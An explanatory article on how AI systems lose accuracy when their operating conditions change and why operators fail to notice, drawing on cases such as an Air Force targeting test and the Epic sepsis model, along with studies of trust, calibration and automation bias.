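# Keeping operators aware of an AI system's limits when its operating environment changes

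## What it means for a system to leave the conditions it was tested in

In an AI-enabled system, a trained model does work that would otherwise fall to a person or a hand-written program, such as reading a scan or keeping a car in its lane. Developers test the system under a limited range of conditions, such as particular cameras, roads, patients and weather. The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises the system and can overrule it, such as a driver, pilot, clinician or weapons crew member. Operators learn what to expect from the system under much the same conditions. When those conditions change, the system can become far less accurate without visibly failing, and the operator may go on trusting it as before.

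A US Air Force test made public in December 2021 is a clear example. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor pointed at a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that covered several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data it "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, while its stated confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data.

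The figures come only from remarks by one officer, Simpson, who did not say how many images were used or how the program expressed its confidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change made the program perform worse. Simpson was describing a test on a second set of data, though Air Force Times later retold the episode as a failure "in real conditions".

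### Capability, confidence and belief

Three quantities matter in a case like this: how often the system is right in the present conditions, how often its output implies it is right, and how often the operator believes it is right. Simpson put the program's accuracy at about 25% and its confidence at 90%. He gave no figure for what any operator believed. With the program equally inaccurate in both cases, an analyst used to the oblique images might have accepted nearly every answer, while one who knew about the new sensor might have checked them all.

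A *confidence figure* is the probability or score that a model attaches to its own output. Statisticians call a model calibrated when those figures match its record, so that of all the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* turn out correct:

Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Subtracting average accuracy from average confidence gives a rough measure of overconfidence. For the Air Force program that is 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65.

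A more careful experiment has since produced the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders (the part of a vision model that turns a picture into numbers) on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding simulated cloud to the test images in five grades of severity. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third grade and 0.15 at the fifth. Almost every model became overconfident, and more so as the cloud thickened. A common safeguard is to pass the least confident answers to a person. Setting aside the least confident tenth raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing under severe cloud because many of the wrong answers carried high confidence. Since the cloud was artificial, the exact percentages are little guide to how a model would perform on a particular satellite's images.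 But the results show that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, which makes it a poor guide for operators just when they need one.

### The operating envelope and distribution shift

The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which tests have shown the system to work. In driving, rail and some other sectors, engineers write the envelope down formally and call it the *operational design domain*, or ODD. An ODD might specify road types, a maximum rainfall or a range of light levels.

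A model may not handle everything its written design domain covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign if only a few training images contain it. Training choices can also cause a model to miss a sign even when the data were available. A car can therefore encounter something its model handles badly while on a permitted road in permitted weather.

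*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. An *out-of-distribution input* is a single case unlike those in the training data. Hodge and colleagues distinguish several forms of shift according to which probability involving the input or the correct answer changes.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while the relation between input and correct answer, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Most of the change in the Air Force case also seems to be of this kind, since the correct label for a missile is the same when it is seen from overhead.

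In a *label shift*, the frequency of the answers, *p(y)*, changes, but the cases belonging to each answer look the same as before, so *p(x|y)* does not change. Suppose a detector catches 90% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, nine in ten alarms are correct. Among 1,000 people in a screening programme where 5% have it, the detector raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about one alarm in three is correct. The detector's two error rates are the same in both settings, and the shift can be hard to see from any single scan because each one looks ordinary. A clinician who still expects nine in ten alarms to be correct will believe far too many of them.

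In a *concept shift*, *p(y|x)* itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a medical body might change the criteria for a diagnosis while the model keeps applying the old ones.

### What the operator expects

A *mental model* is the operator's working idea of what the system does, when it works and when it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reduces it to a function *m(x)* that returns "true" for each case where the person trusts the system to be right and "false" for the rest. Actual mental models are rougher, because people build them from limited experience. The simplification is still useful here because it shows how a change of environment can make many of the "true" values wrong while the operator's *m* stays the same.

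An *automation surprise* occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The term comes largely from aviation. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found the risk greatest when a system acts without being instructed to immediately beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, and by then they might have had little time to recover. Such surprises can happen even when nothing is broken. *Failure to Launch*, a guide to AI failures from the American research organisation MITRE, lists mistaken assumptions about the environment among the causes and notes that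 users can be unable to predict a system that is working properly.

A system that leaves the conditions it was tested in does not always surprise its operators. An aircraft's failure to descend is easy to notice, but a wrong label on an aerial image, shown with 90% confidence, looks just like a correct one. The analyst may learn of the error much later or never.

### Trust, reliance and bias

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where that person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still have no time to engage it.

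They describe how well trust fits a system by three properties:

- *Calibration* is the match between trust and capability. A radiologist who expects a tumour detector to be right nine times in ten, when it is, has calibrated trust.
- *Resolution* is how far trust changes as capability changes. If a new scanner cuts the detector's accuracy from 90% to 40% and the radiologist's trust slips from 90% to 85%, resolution is poor.
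- *Specificity* is the attachment of trust to a particular function or moment. A driver shows it by trusting lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow, and by judging the emergency braking separately.

"Calibration" can thus describe either a model's confidence figures or a person's trust. When an operator takes a confidence figure at face value, any error in the figure carries over to the operator's trust. An operator who did this with the Air Force program would have overtrusted it by about 65 percentage points.

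*Over-reliance* means following the system where it is wrong or unfit for the conditions, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it where it is right. Older literature, including Lee and See, calls these misuse and disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious can replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

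*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring algorithms, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues in place of their own careful search for information. This can lead to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong recommendation.

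*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of prescribing errors in simulated scenarios. Compared with no support, correct support reduced errors by 58.8% and incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. A change of environment can make a system's advice wrong more often without any sign of this on the screen. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a hypothetical example in which a usually reliable model confidently returns a low cancer risk for a case unlike its training data, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. There is evidence for each part of this scenario.

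### Three kinds of change

A system can leave its tested conditions because someone moves it to a new place or population, because conditions change around it, or because someone alters the system itself. Real cases mix these causes. The Air Force test combined a new sensor, a change to the system, with a new viewing angle and a different number of missiles.

A move is the easiest kind of change to notice because somebody decides on it. The 2025 survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a medical imaging model that may perform poorly at a second hospital because the scanners, patients or imaging protocols differ. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the UK, where vehicle types, weather and road layouts are different. A system can also move to a new role within the same building, as in their example of a hospital robot that has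 worked with medical staff and begins to deal with patients. A move has a date and usually a person responsible for it, so there is an obvious moment to ask whether the old test results still apply.

When conditions change around a stationary system, there is no such moment. Some of these changes are quick, as when rain or fog exceeds what the designers anticipated or a camera begins to produce blurred images. A US regulator's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software concerns poor visibility. A system's accuracy in such conditions can be far below its overall figure, as with the Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. An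 analyst who always trusted Maven at 60% would be well calibrated on average, but would trust it at least twice as much as it deserved in fog and somewhat too little in clear conditions. A more accurate average would not correct this problem, which Lee and See call low temporal specificity.

Other changes are slow. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) trace drift in deployed models either to changes in the population or to faults that develop in the software that prepares the model's input data. The correct answers needed to check the model often arrive late or not at all, so organisations tend to monitor the input data instead. But as Leest and colleagues point out, detecting a shift does not show how it has affected the model's performance. Some shifts are harmless, so an operator who is warned about every shift learns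 little about when to stop trusting the system.

Changing the system can also take it outside the conditions it was tested in, even if its environment stays the same. An operating envelope is specific to a particular system in particular conditions, so a new version can have a different one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a model that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor now wrongly trusts the model on the group for which she checks it least. A monitor that checks only for unusual inputs would not detect the problem, because the ward, the patients and the incoming data are the same.

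To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues had paid online workers play a game in which an AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that players could learn, such as failing on blue squares. Players could accept its label or pay for a correct answer. Accepting a wrong label cost four times what accepting a right one earned, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received an update that raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% but introduced errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly. These players then did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to learn the new error pattern. Their performance later settled again, so the harm came mainly from the period of relearning. Relearning would take longer for a doctor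 who has to wait to see which patients are readmitted, because players in the game found out immediately when they had been wrong.

Ordinary retraining can produce many such new errors. Bansal and colleagues made six comparisons using models that predicted reoffending, credit default or death in hospital. In each, they trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacement always performed better overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old model had got right. Few real updates increase the training data 25-fold, so the usual disruption is probably smaller.

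## Why operators do not notice that the limits have moved

Few operators get feedback as quickly as the players in Bansal and colleagues' game. When a system moves to a new environment, its operators know how it performed somewhere else, but they may hear about its new mistakes months later or never. Even a careful operator can therefore miss a large fall in accuracy.

### An old record swamps a new one

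Suppose an operator has checked 200 of a system's outputs at one site and found 190 correct. The system moves to a second site, where 14 of the first 20 outputs are correct. How accurate should she now think the system is?

One standard method starts from a uniform prior, which means that before seeing any outputs she treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* correct outputs out of *n*, her estimate of the chance that the next one is correct is

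(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The answer depends heavily on which cases she counts:

| Cases counted | Correct | Total | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old site only | 190 | 200 | 95% |
| Both sites pooled | 204 | 220 | 92% |
| New site only | 14 | 20 | 68% |
| Old site at one-tenth weight, plus new site | 33 | 40 | 81% |

Pooling the results makes sense only if the system is equally accurate at both sites, and the new results are strong evidence that it is not. A system that was still right 95% of the time would make six or more errors in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 20 cases. But an operator who keeps a single running total has no reason to do that calculation, and her pooled estimate of accuracy has fallen by only two or three percentage points. If the system stayed 70% accurate at the new site, her estimate would not fall to 80% until she had seen 294 cases there.

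Starting afresh has a drawback too, because twenty cases give only a rough estimate. With the same prior, the new site's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If the two sites were alike, discarding 200 good observations could lead her to reject a sound system after an unlucky start. Giving the old record less weight, as in the last row, is a compromise, but the right weight depends on how similar the sites are, which she usually cannot tell from the outputs alone.

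Experiments show people carrying over old experience in a similar way, though they do not do this sum in their heads. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from 100 people who each worked through 30 chess problems with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant's advice went from 80% correct to 20% correct after the twentieth problem. That group made good final choices 69.6% of the time over the ten problems before the change and 20.8% over the next five, close to what they would have scored by always taking the advice. Over the last five, the figure recovered only to 32.8%. The choices players made before seeing any advice did not get noticeably worse, so the problems had not become harder. Of the 48 players in the group whose earlier scores were high enough for comparison, only 8.3% got back to at least nine-tenths of their own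 previous level.

Ten problems gave players little time to adapt. Even a player who knew every result and kept one running tally would have estimated the assistant's accuracy at 59% at the end. But few real changes of environment cut accuracy from 80% to 20% overnight, and a smaller drop would be harder for an operator to notice.

The old record that operators rely on may not be their own. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that both the accuracy people were told about and the accuracy they observed could affect their trust. A figure from the provider's tests can therefore shape trust at a site where nobody has tested the system. People may also form firm opinions after very little experience. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people generalise from a few exchanges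 with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It reports that, where mistakes had serious consequences, people drew overconfident conclusions about the largest models.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The operator at the second site can count 14 correct outputs only if she learns which ones were correct. Otherwise her estimate stays at 95%, however inaccurate the system has become.

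Operators often lack feedback on whether a model's predictions were right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the examples of college admissions and long-term investment, where years may pass before anyone can judge a prediction. Sometimes the decision itself prevents feedback, as when a college rejects an applicant on a model's advice and never sees how that applicant would have done there.

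In medicine, the outcomes that operators don't see can also be the most serious ones. Follow-up tests will often expose a screening system's false alarms. But if the system clears a patient who has the disease, the diagnosis may come two years later at another hospital. The clinician who used the system may therefore learn about many of its false alarms but almost none of its misses.

Partial feedback can mislead an operator nearly as much as no feedback. Suppose only two of the six errors at the second site cause trouble she can see, and she counts the other four as successes. She then records 18 successes out of 20 there. The pooled estimate is 94%, almost where it began, and even a fresh tally gives 86%, although the system has been right only 70% of the time.

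### A long run of success reduces checking

An operator who trusts a system checks it less, which can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches an error, and each uncaught error takes an hour to repair. At 95% accuracy, an unchecked output adds about three minutes of repair time on average, so checking wastes time. At the new site's 68% accuracy, it adds about 19 minutes, so she should check everything. But an operator who has pooled her records believes accuracy is 92%, which puts the average repair time at just under five minutes, so she still does not check. As a result, she does not collect the results that would correct her estimate.

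Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described a wider version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poor at watching a system when very little happens, and that they lose the skills they need to take over because they no longer practise them. She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the controller can no longer do so.

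Nadine Sarter and David Woods found a related problem among airline pilots in the 1990s. Pilots who managed a flight computer comfortably on ordinary flights could have serious gaps in their understanding of what it would do in unusual situations. They were often unaware of these gaps because ordinary flights seldom exposed them. A change of environment can put an operator in situations where their understanding of the system has never been tested.

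*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI. It restates what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, its operators become less likely to know what they need to know when they must take over. With machine learning, operators also have no readable rules from which to work out a system's limits, and the system may change as it learns.

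Operators can compensate for an unreliable system by watching it more closely when they expect it to perform poorly. According to Endsley, AI also weakens this defence, because people must first realise that their own awareness is poor. Her analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and objective measures of their awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that she cites, 46% believed that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both could be true, since a driver freed from steering can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others.

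One of Endsley's five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", was based on the systems of early 2023 and is now outdated. Her argument about operators does not depend on that claim, and if she is right, more capable systems make the problem worse.

Recent evidence on AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, supports the same conclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next action stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports.

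*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gives more direct evidence on lost skill. Participants who had asked an AI assistant for direct answers later solved 65% of the test problems. Their scores were lower than before the AI phase and lower than those of the other groups, which held steady or improved. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, some of the difference may come from the participants themselves rather than from how they used it. If the effect is real, it matters when the operating environment changes, because an operator who can no longer do the task well has trouble recognising a wrong answer.

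### Output that looks the same on both sides of the limit

Operators who do not see outcomes usually cannot tell when a system has left its operating envelope, because its behavior looks the same. As with the aerial images, a classifier's wrong labels can look just like its right ones and carry high confidence. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs whether or not the analysis is sound.

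Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the consequences in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. In product-development work that suited the model, consultants who used it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. The researchers also designed a business problem just beyond the model's ability that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details buried in interview notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

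Each consultant worked on only one kind of task, so trust built up on the easy tasks did not cause the losses on the hard one. More likely, the model's wrong answer was persuasive and looked like its right ones. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the 2023 boundary is a poor guide to what a current model can do. Users still face the same difficulty wherever the boundary now lies, because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

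*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) studied how people rely on a model under covariate shift, when it meets unfamiliar data. According to the summary in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, even though it performed worse on them. One possible reason is that unfamiliar cases also make people less sure of themselves, and so more willing to accept help.

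A larger study the same year, Liu, Lai and Tan's *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), gave mixed results. It used three tasks, with 1,296 online participants on each. Two tasks asked whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or would reoffend within two years. The researchers trained the models for these tasks only on defendants above a cut-off age of 25 or 26, then tested them on younger defendants too. In the third task, participants and a model predicted a person's profession from a short biography, and the out-of-distribution cases were biographies of under 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it.

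| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the two tasks about defendants, people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases, including cases where the model was wrong. In the profession task they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, as in Chiang and Yin's experiment. Lack of skill does not obviously explain this, since people working alone did better on the short, unfamiliar biographies than on the long ones. People were more cautious about the model's advice on young defendants, the unfamiliar group, but with its help they still did not significantly outperform the model alone.

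The lower agreement is also weaker evidence of caution than it seems. Liu and colleagues counted agreement whenever the person and the model gave the same answer, even in groups that never saw the model's answer. By that measure, a person who ignores a model completely may agree with it less often when it gets worse. Their results therefore do not establish that operators notice a shift, and Chiang and Yin's results suggest that operators may respond to one in the wrong direction.

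Professional experience appears to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In two further datasets that Shaoshan Liu reanalysed, participants gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and then answered again. When the recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell from 51% to 34% among 244 people judging art, and from 51% to 44% among 223 participants judging skin cases, who had an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. The dermatology group also resisted good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art study. Resistance to a failing system can therefore come from a general reluctance to take advice, which would make operators under-rely on the system wherever it works.

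### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Without outcomes, an operator still has her own opinion of each case and can see how often the system shares it. This can be a useful guide. Suppose both give a yes-or-no answer, the operator is right with probability *h*, the system is right with probability *a*, and they make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

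Pr(agree) = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. An operator who is right 80% of the time will then agree with it 62% of the time instead of 77%, a drop she might well notice. If she is right only 60% of the time, agreement falls from 59% to 54%, which she would probably miss. The drop is therefore hardest to notice when the new environment is unfamiliar to her too, or when years of automation have weakened her own skill.

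The assumption that errors are independent can also fail. A model that learned from the decisions of clinicians at one hospital may share their blind spots. When the patient population changes, the clinicians and the model can make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Lu and Yin showed how strongly this cue affects people. In their first experiment, 301 online participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Most people felt sure about the first 20 cases, though they were not always right. The researchers set the model to match the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases, depending on the group, but kept its accuracy at 70% in every group. All the groups then saw the same model predictions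 on ten harder cases.

Participants whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to follow it on the harder cases, whether it was right or wrong. The highest-agreement group switched from their own answer to the model's more often than the lowest-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. The highest-agreement group also believed the model was more accurate, although it was not. Operators who judge a system in a new environment by how often it agrees with them will tend to rely too much on one that shares their mistakes and too little on one that could correct them.

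In a second experiment, 466 participants also learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases after completing them, which was either 50% or 80%. People then relied on the model more when its accuracy was higher, and past agreement no longer had a reliable effect. This is encouraging for anyone able to measure accuracy at the new site. It also suggests that a high figure from the old site might lead an operator to dismiss a run of disagreements that should have worried her, though Lu and Yin did not test this.

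Their third experiment gave its 402 participants no accuracy figure for the model. People relied on the model less when it disagreed with them on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about the cases where it agreed with them. An operator who is unsure of most cases at a new site may therefore take little warning from the few where she is confident the system is wrong.

### An error in one head or a failure of the arrangement

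These findings have two interpretations, which lead to different remedies. Robert de Boer and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasted them in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017). On the first, a surprise is an individual error in which the operator's mental model did not match reality. On the second, people make sense of a situation using information from their colleagues, instruments and procedures, and a surprise means that these together failed to show what was happening.

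Either account can explain why the doctor did not notice that her readmission model had begun to fail on elderly patients after an update. An investigator using the first would say that she relied on an outdated mental model and did not check. An investigator using the second would ask why the hospital installed a version with different errors without telling her, and why she had no way to see the difference.

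If the fault lies in the operator's understanding, she can improve it by training on the new environment, practising the task without the system, and learning to start a new tally of the system's results after a move. Training can also cause the problem. Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq war, for example, had learned to trust their air-defence system too readily. The case for blaming the operator's understanding is strongest when she had the evidence and misjudged it, as when she sees six errors in 20 cases and still believes the system is 92% accurate. Training may also be the only remedy available to a deployer if the provider will not change the product.

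But better understanding does not always lead to better decisions. In another dataset from Shaoshan Liu's reanalysis, 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice, and some took a tutorial designed to correct their view of their own performance. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. The tutorial made no detectable difference to how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. Dekker makes a more basic objection, that the individual reading relies on hindsight. The investigator knows which detail mattered, but the operator saw it among many that did not.

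If the arrangement is at fault, much of the work moves to the provider and deployer. They would measure accuracy at the new site, send outcomes back to the people who made the decisions, announce what an update changed, and flag unusual cases on the display. *Warnings and Endorsements* explores this last approach in its research on outliers. Mitchell and colleagues argue for a similar division of labour with AI agents. They want developers to build interfaces that help users understand again what an agent is doing when they have lost track, and deployers to rotate staff and preserve their skills. They think users now do nearly all the oversight.

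De Boer and Dekker's survey of airline pilots fits this second reading well. But the pilots were describing their own surprises, and people may recall a confusing instrument more easily than a lapse of attention. There are practical objections too. Each added warning is one more thing to monitor, and a failure attributed to the whole arrangement may become nobody's job to fix. Endsley notes that even developers often don't know which features a learned model uses, so the provider may not know the limits either.

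The choice of remedy should depend on whether the operator had the evidence she needed. Training can help an operator who saw the errors and gave them too little weight. It cannot help much when she never learns the outcomes and the output looks the same as before, as is usual just after the environment changes. The doctor can learn to double-check the model on elderly patients only after someone has measured its errors and found that they now occur in that group.

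## Stating the limits and rechecking them before a move

Before anyone can tell operators that a system works less well in a new environment, somebody has to find out. Most of that work falls to the *provider*, the organisation that makes the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that puts it to use. It has six steps:

1. List the conditions that affect how well the system works, including who will use it.
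2. Give each condition a range that someone can measure.
3. Record the evidence for each range: how many cases, from where, and with how many errors.
4. Compare the new environment with the list.
5. Run the system in the new environment without acting on its output, and compare that output with the correct answers.
6. Decide whether to proceed, restrict the system to some of the conditions, or retrain it.

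The same list can be used for many moves, but each new site needs its own comparison and its own *silent trial*, a run in which nobody acts on the output.

### Writing limits that someone can check

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, an operational design domain can cover weather, geography, time of day and whether certain road features are present. A German specification published in 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, applies the term to AI systems in rail. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, quotes one purpose of a written domain, which is to let developers work out which sensors or data they need to tell whether the system is inside it. This requires limits that can be measured. A driver and an engineer may disagree about "poor visibility", but they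 can both check "visibility below 100 metres" against an instrument.

The paper's example is a factory inspection model from Confiance.AI, a French research programme, used to find welding defects in photographs. Experts in the process set acceptable limits for the image's brightness, its rotation (between −30° and +30°) and the displacement of the piece within it (up to 5 mm). The table below adds invented test evidence and an invented new factory to show how a deployer could use these limits.

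| Condition | Stated range | Evidence | New factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Between a set minimum and maximum | 1,200 images, 40 of them near the minimum | Near the minimum on night shifts |
| Rotation | −30° to +30° | 900 images across the whole range | −10° to +10° |
| Displacement | Up to 5 mm | 600 images, none beyond 5 mm | Up to 7 mm |

Rotation is not an obstacle to this move. Displacement is outside the range, though a better clamp might solve the problem more cheaply than a new model. The night shift's brightness is inside the stated range, so a hurried reader would approve it, but only 40 test images resemble the night shift. The evidence column shows how much of the written design domain is also within the operating envelope.

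### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the model made no errors on those 40 dark images. Its true failure rate in the dark could still be about 7%.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives is the solution of

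(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, a system with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures a day in a factory that inspects 10,000 parts daily. One failure in the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Under this rule, rare events require larger trials. In a trial of 300 patients of whom 2% are ill, only the six ill patients test whether the system misses the disease. If it catches all six, it could still miss as many as 39% of ill patients in the long run. To include 300 ill patients, the trial would need about 15,000 people.

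Testing alone can hardly clear an AI system for the most safety-critical work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, but rail standards require even the lowest grade of safety function to produce a hazard less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that by testing would take 300,000 hours without a hazard, or 34 years for a single unit. The strictest grade would take about 34,000 years. Running many units at once shortens the test, but rail companies currently use AI only for work that is not safety-critical.

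The arithmetic holds only if each trial is an independent draw from the conditions in which the system will be used. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, stresses that software failures are systematic. Unlike a worn bearing, which fails at a random moment, a software fault recurs whenever the same circumstances do. Three hundred photographs of one weld are therefore closer to one trial than to 300. Similarly, 300 clean results from the old factory put no limit on the failure rate at the new one, where the mix of cases is different.

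### The same test where fewer people are ill

A deployer can work out with a pencil how far a move will change the reliability of a detector's alarms, the effect seen earlier in the screening programme. Let *sensitivity* be the share of ill people the test flags, *specificity* the share of healthy people it clears, and *π* the share of people who are ill. The share of alarms that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, is

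sensitivity × *π* / [sensitivity × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)]

At a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would raise 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69% of its alarms would be right. At a clinic where 2% are ill, the same test would raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 16% would be right. Its all-clears would be slightly more reliable, with 99.8% correct instead of 97%.

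The deployer needs only an estimate of how common the disease is at the new site, so this check takes the least work of any in the procedure. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move.

### A sepsis model that varied from hospital to hospital

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. A common measure for such models is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, the claimed AUC for Epic's model was 0.76 to 0.83.

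In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Those counts imply that about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model still had some value, since it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

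A different rate of sepsis cannot by itself explain the lower AUC, because AUC does not depend on how common a condition is. One cause was that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little meaning to a health system or its patients. The evidence recorded for a range should therefore include the definition of a correct answer. Without it, a deployer may rely on a high score for predicting something the new site does not need to predict.

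Another possible cause is that some of the health data behind the model's scores encode what clinicians already believe. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect this in a later Michigan study, which compared the scores with the timing of treatment. A model built on such data can look accurate while telling clinicians little they did not know.

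The model's performance at other hospitals varied too much to support a single estimate of how good it was. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (strong) in external studies.

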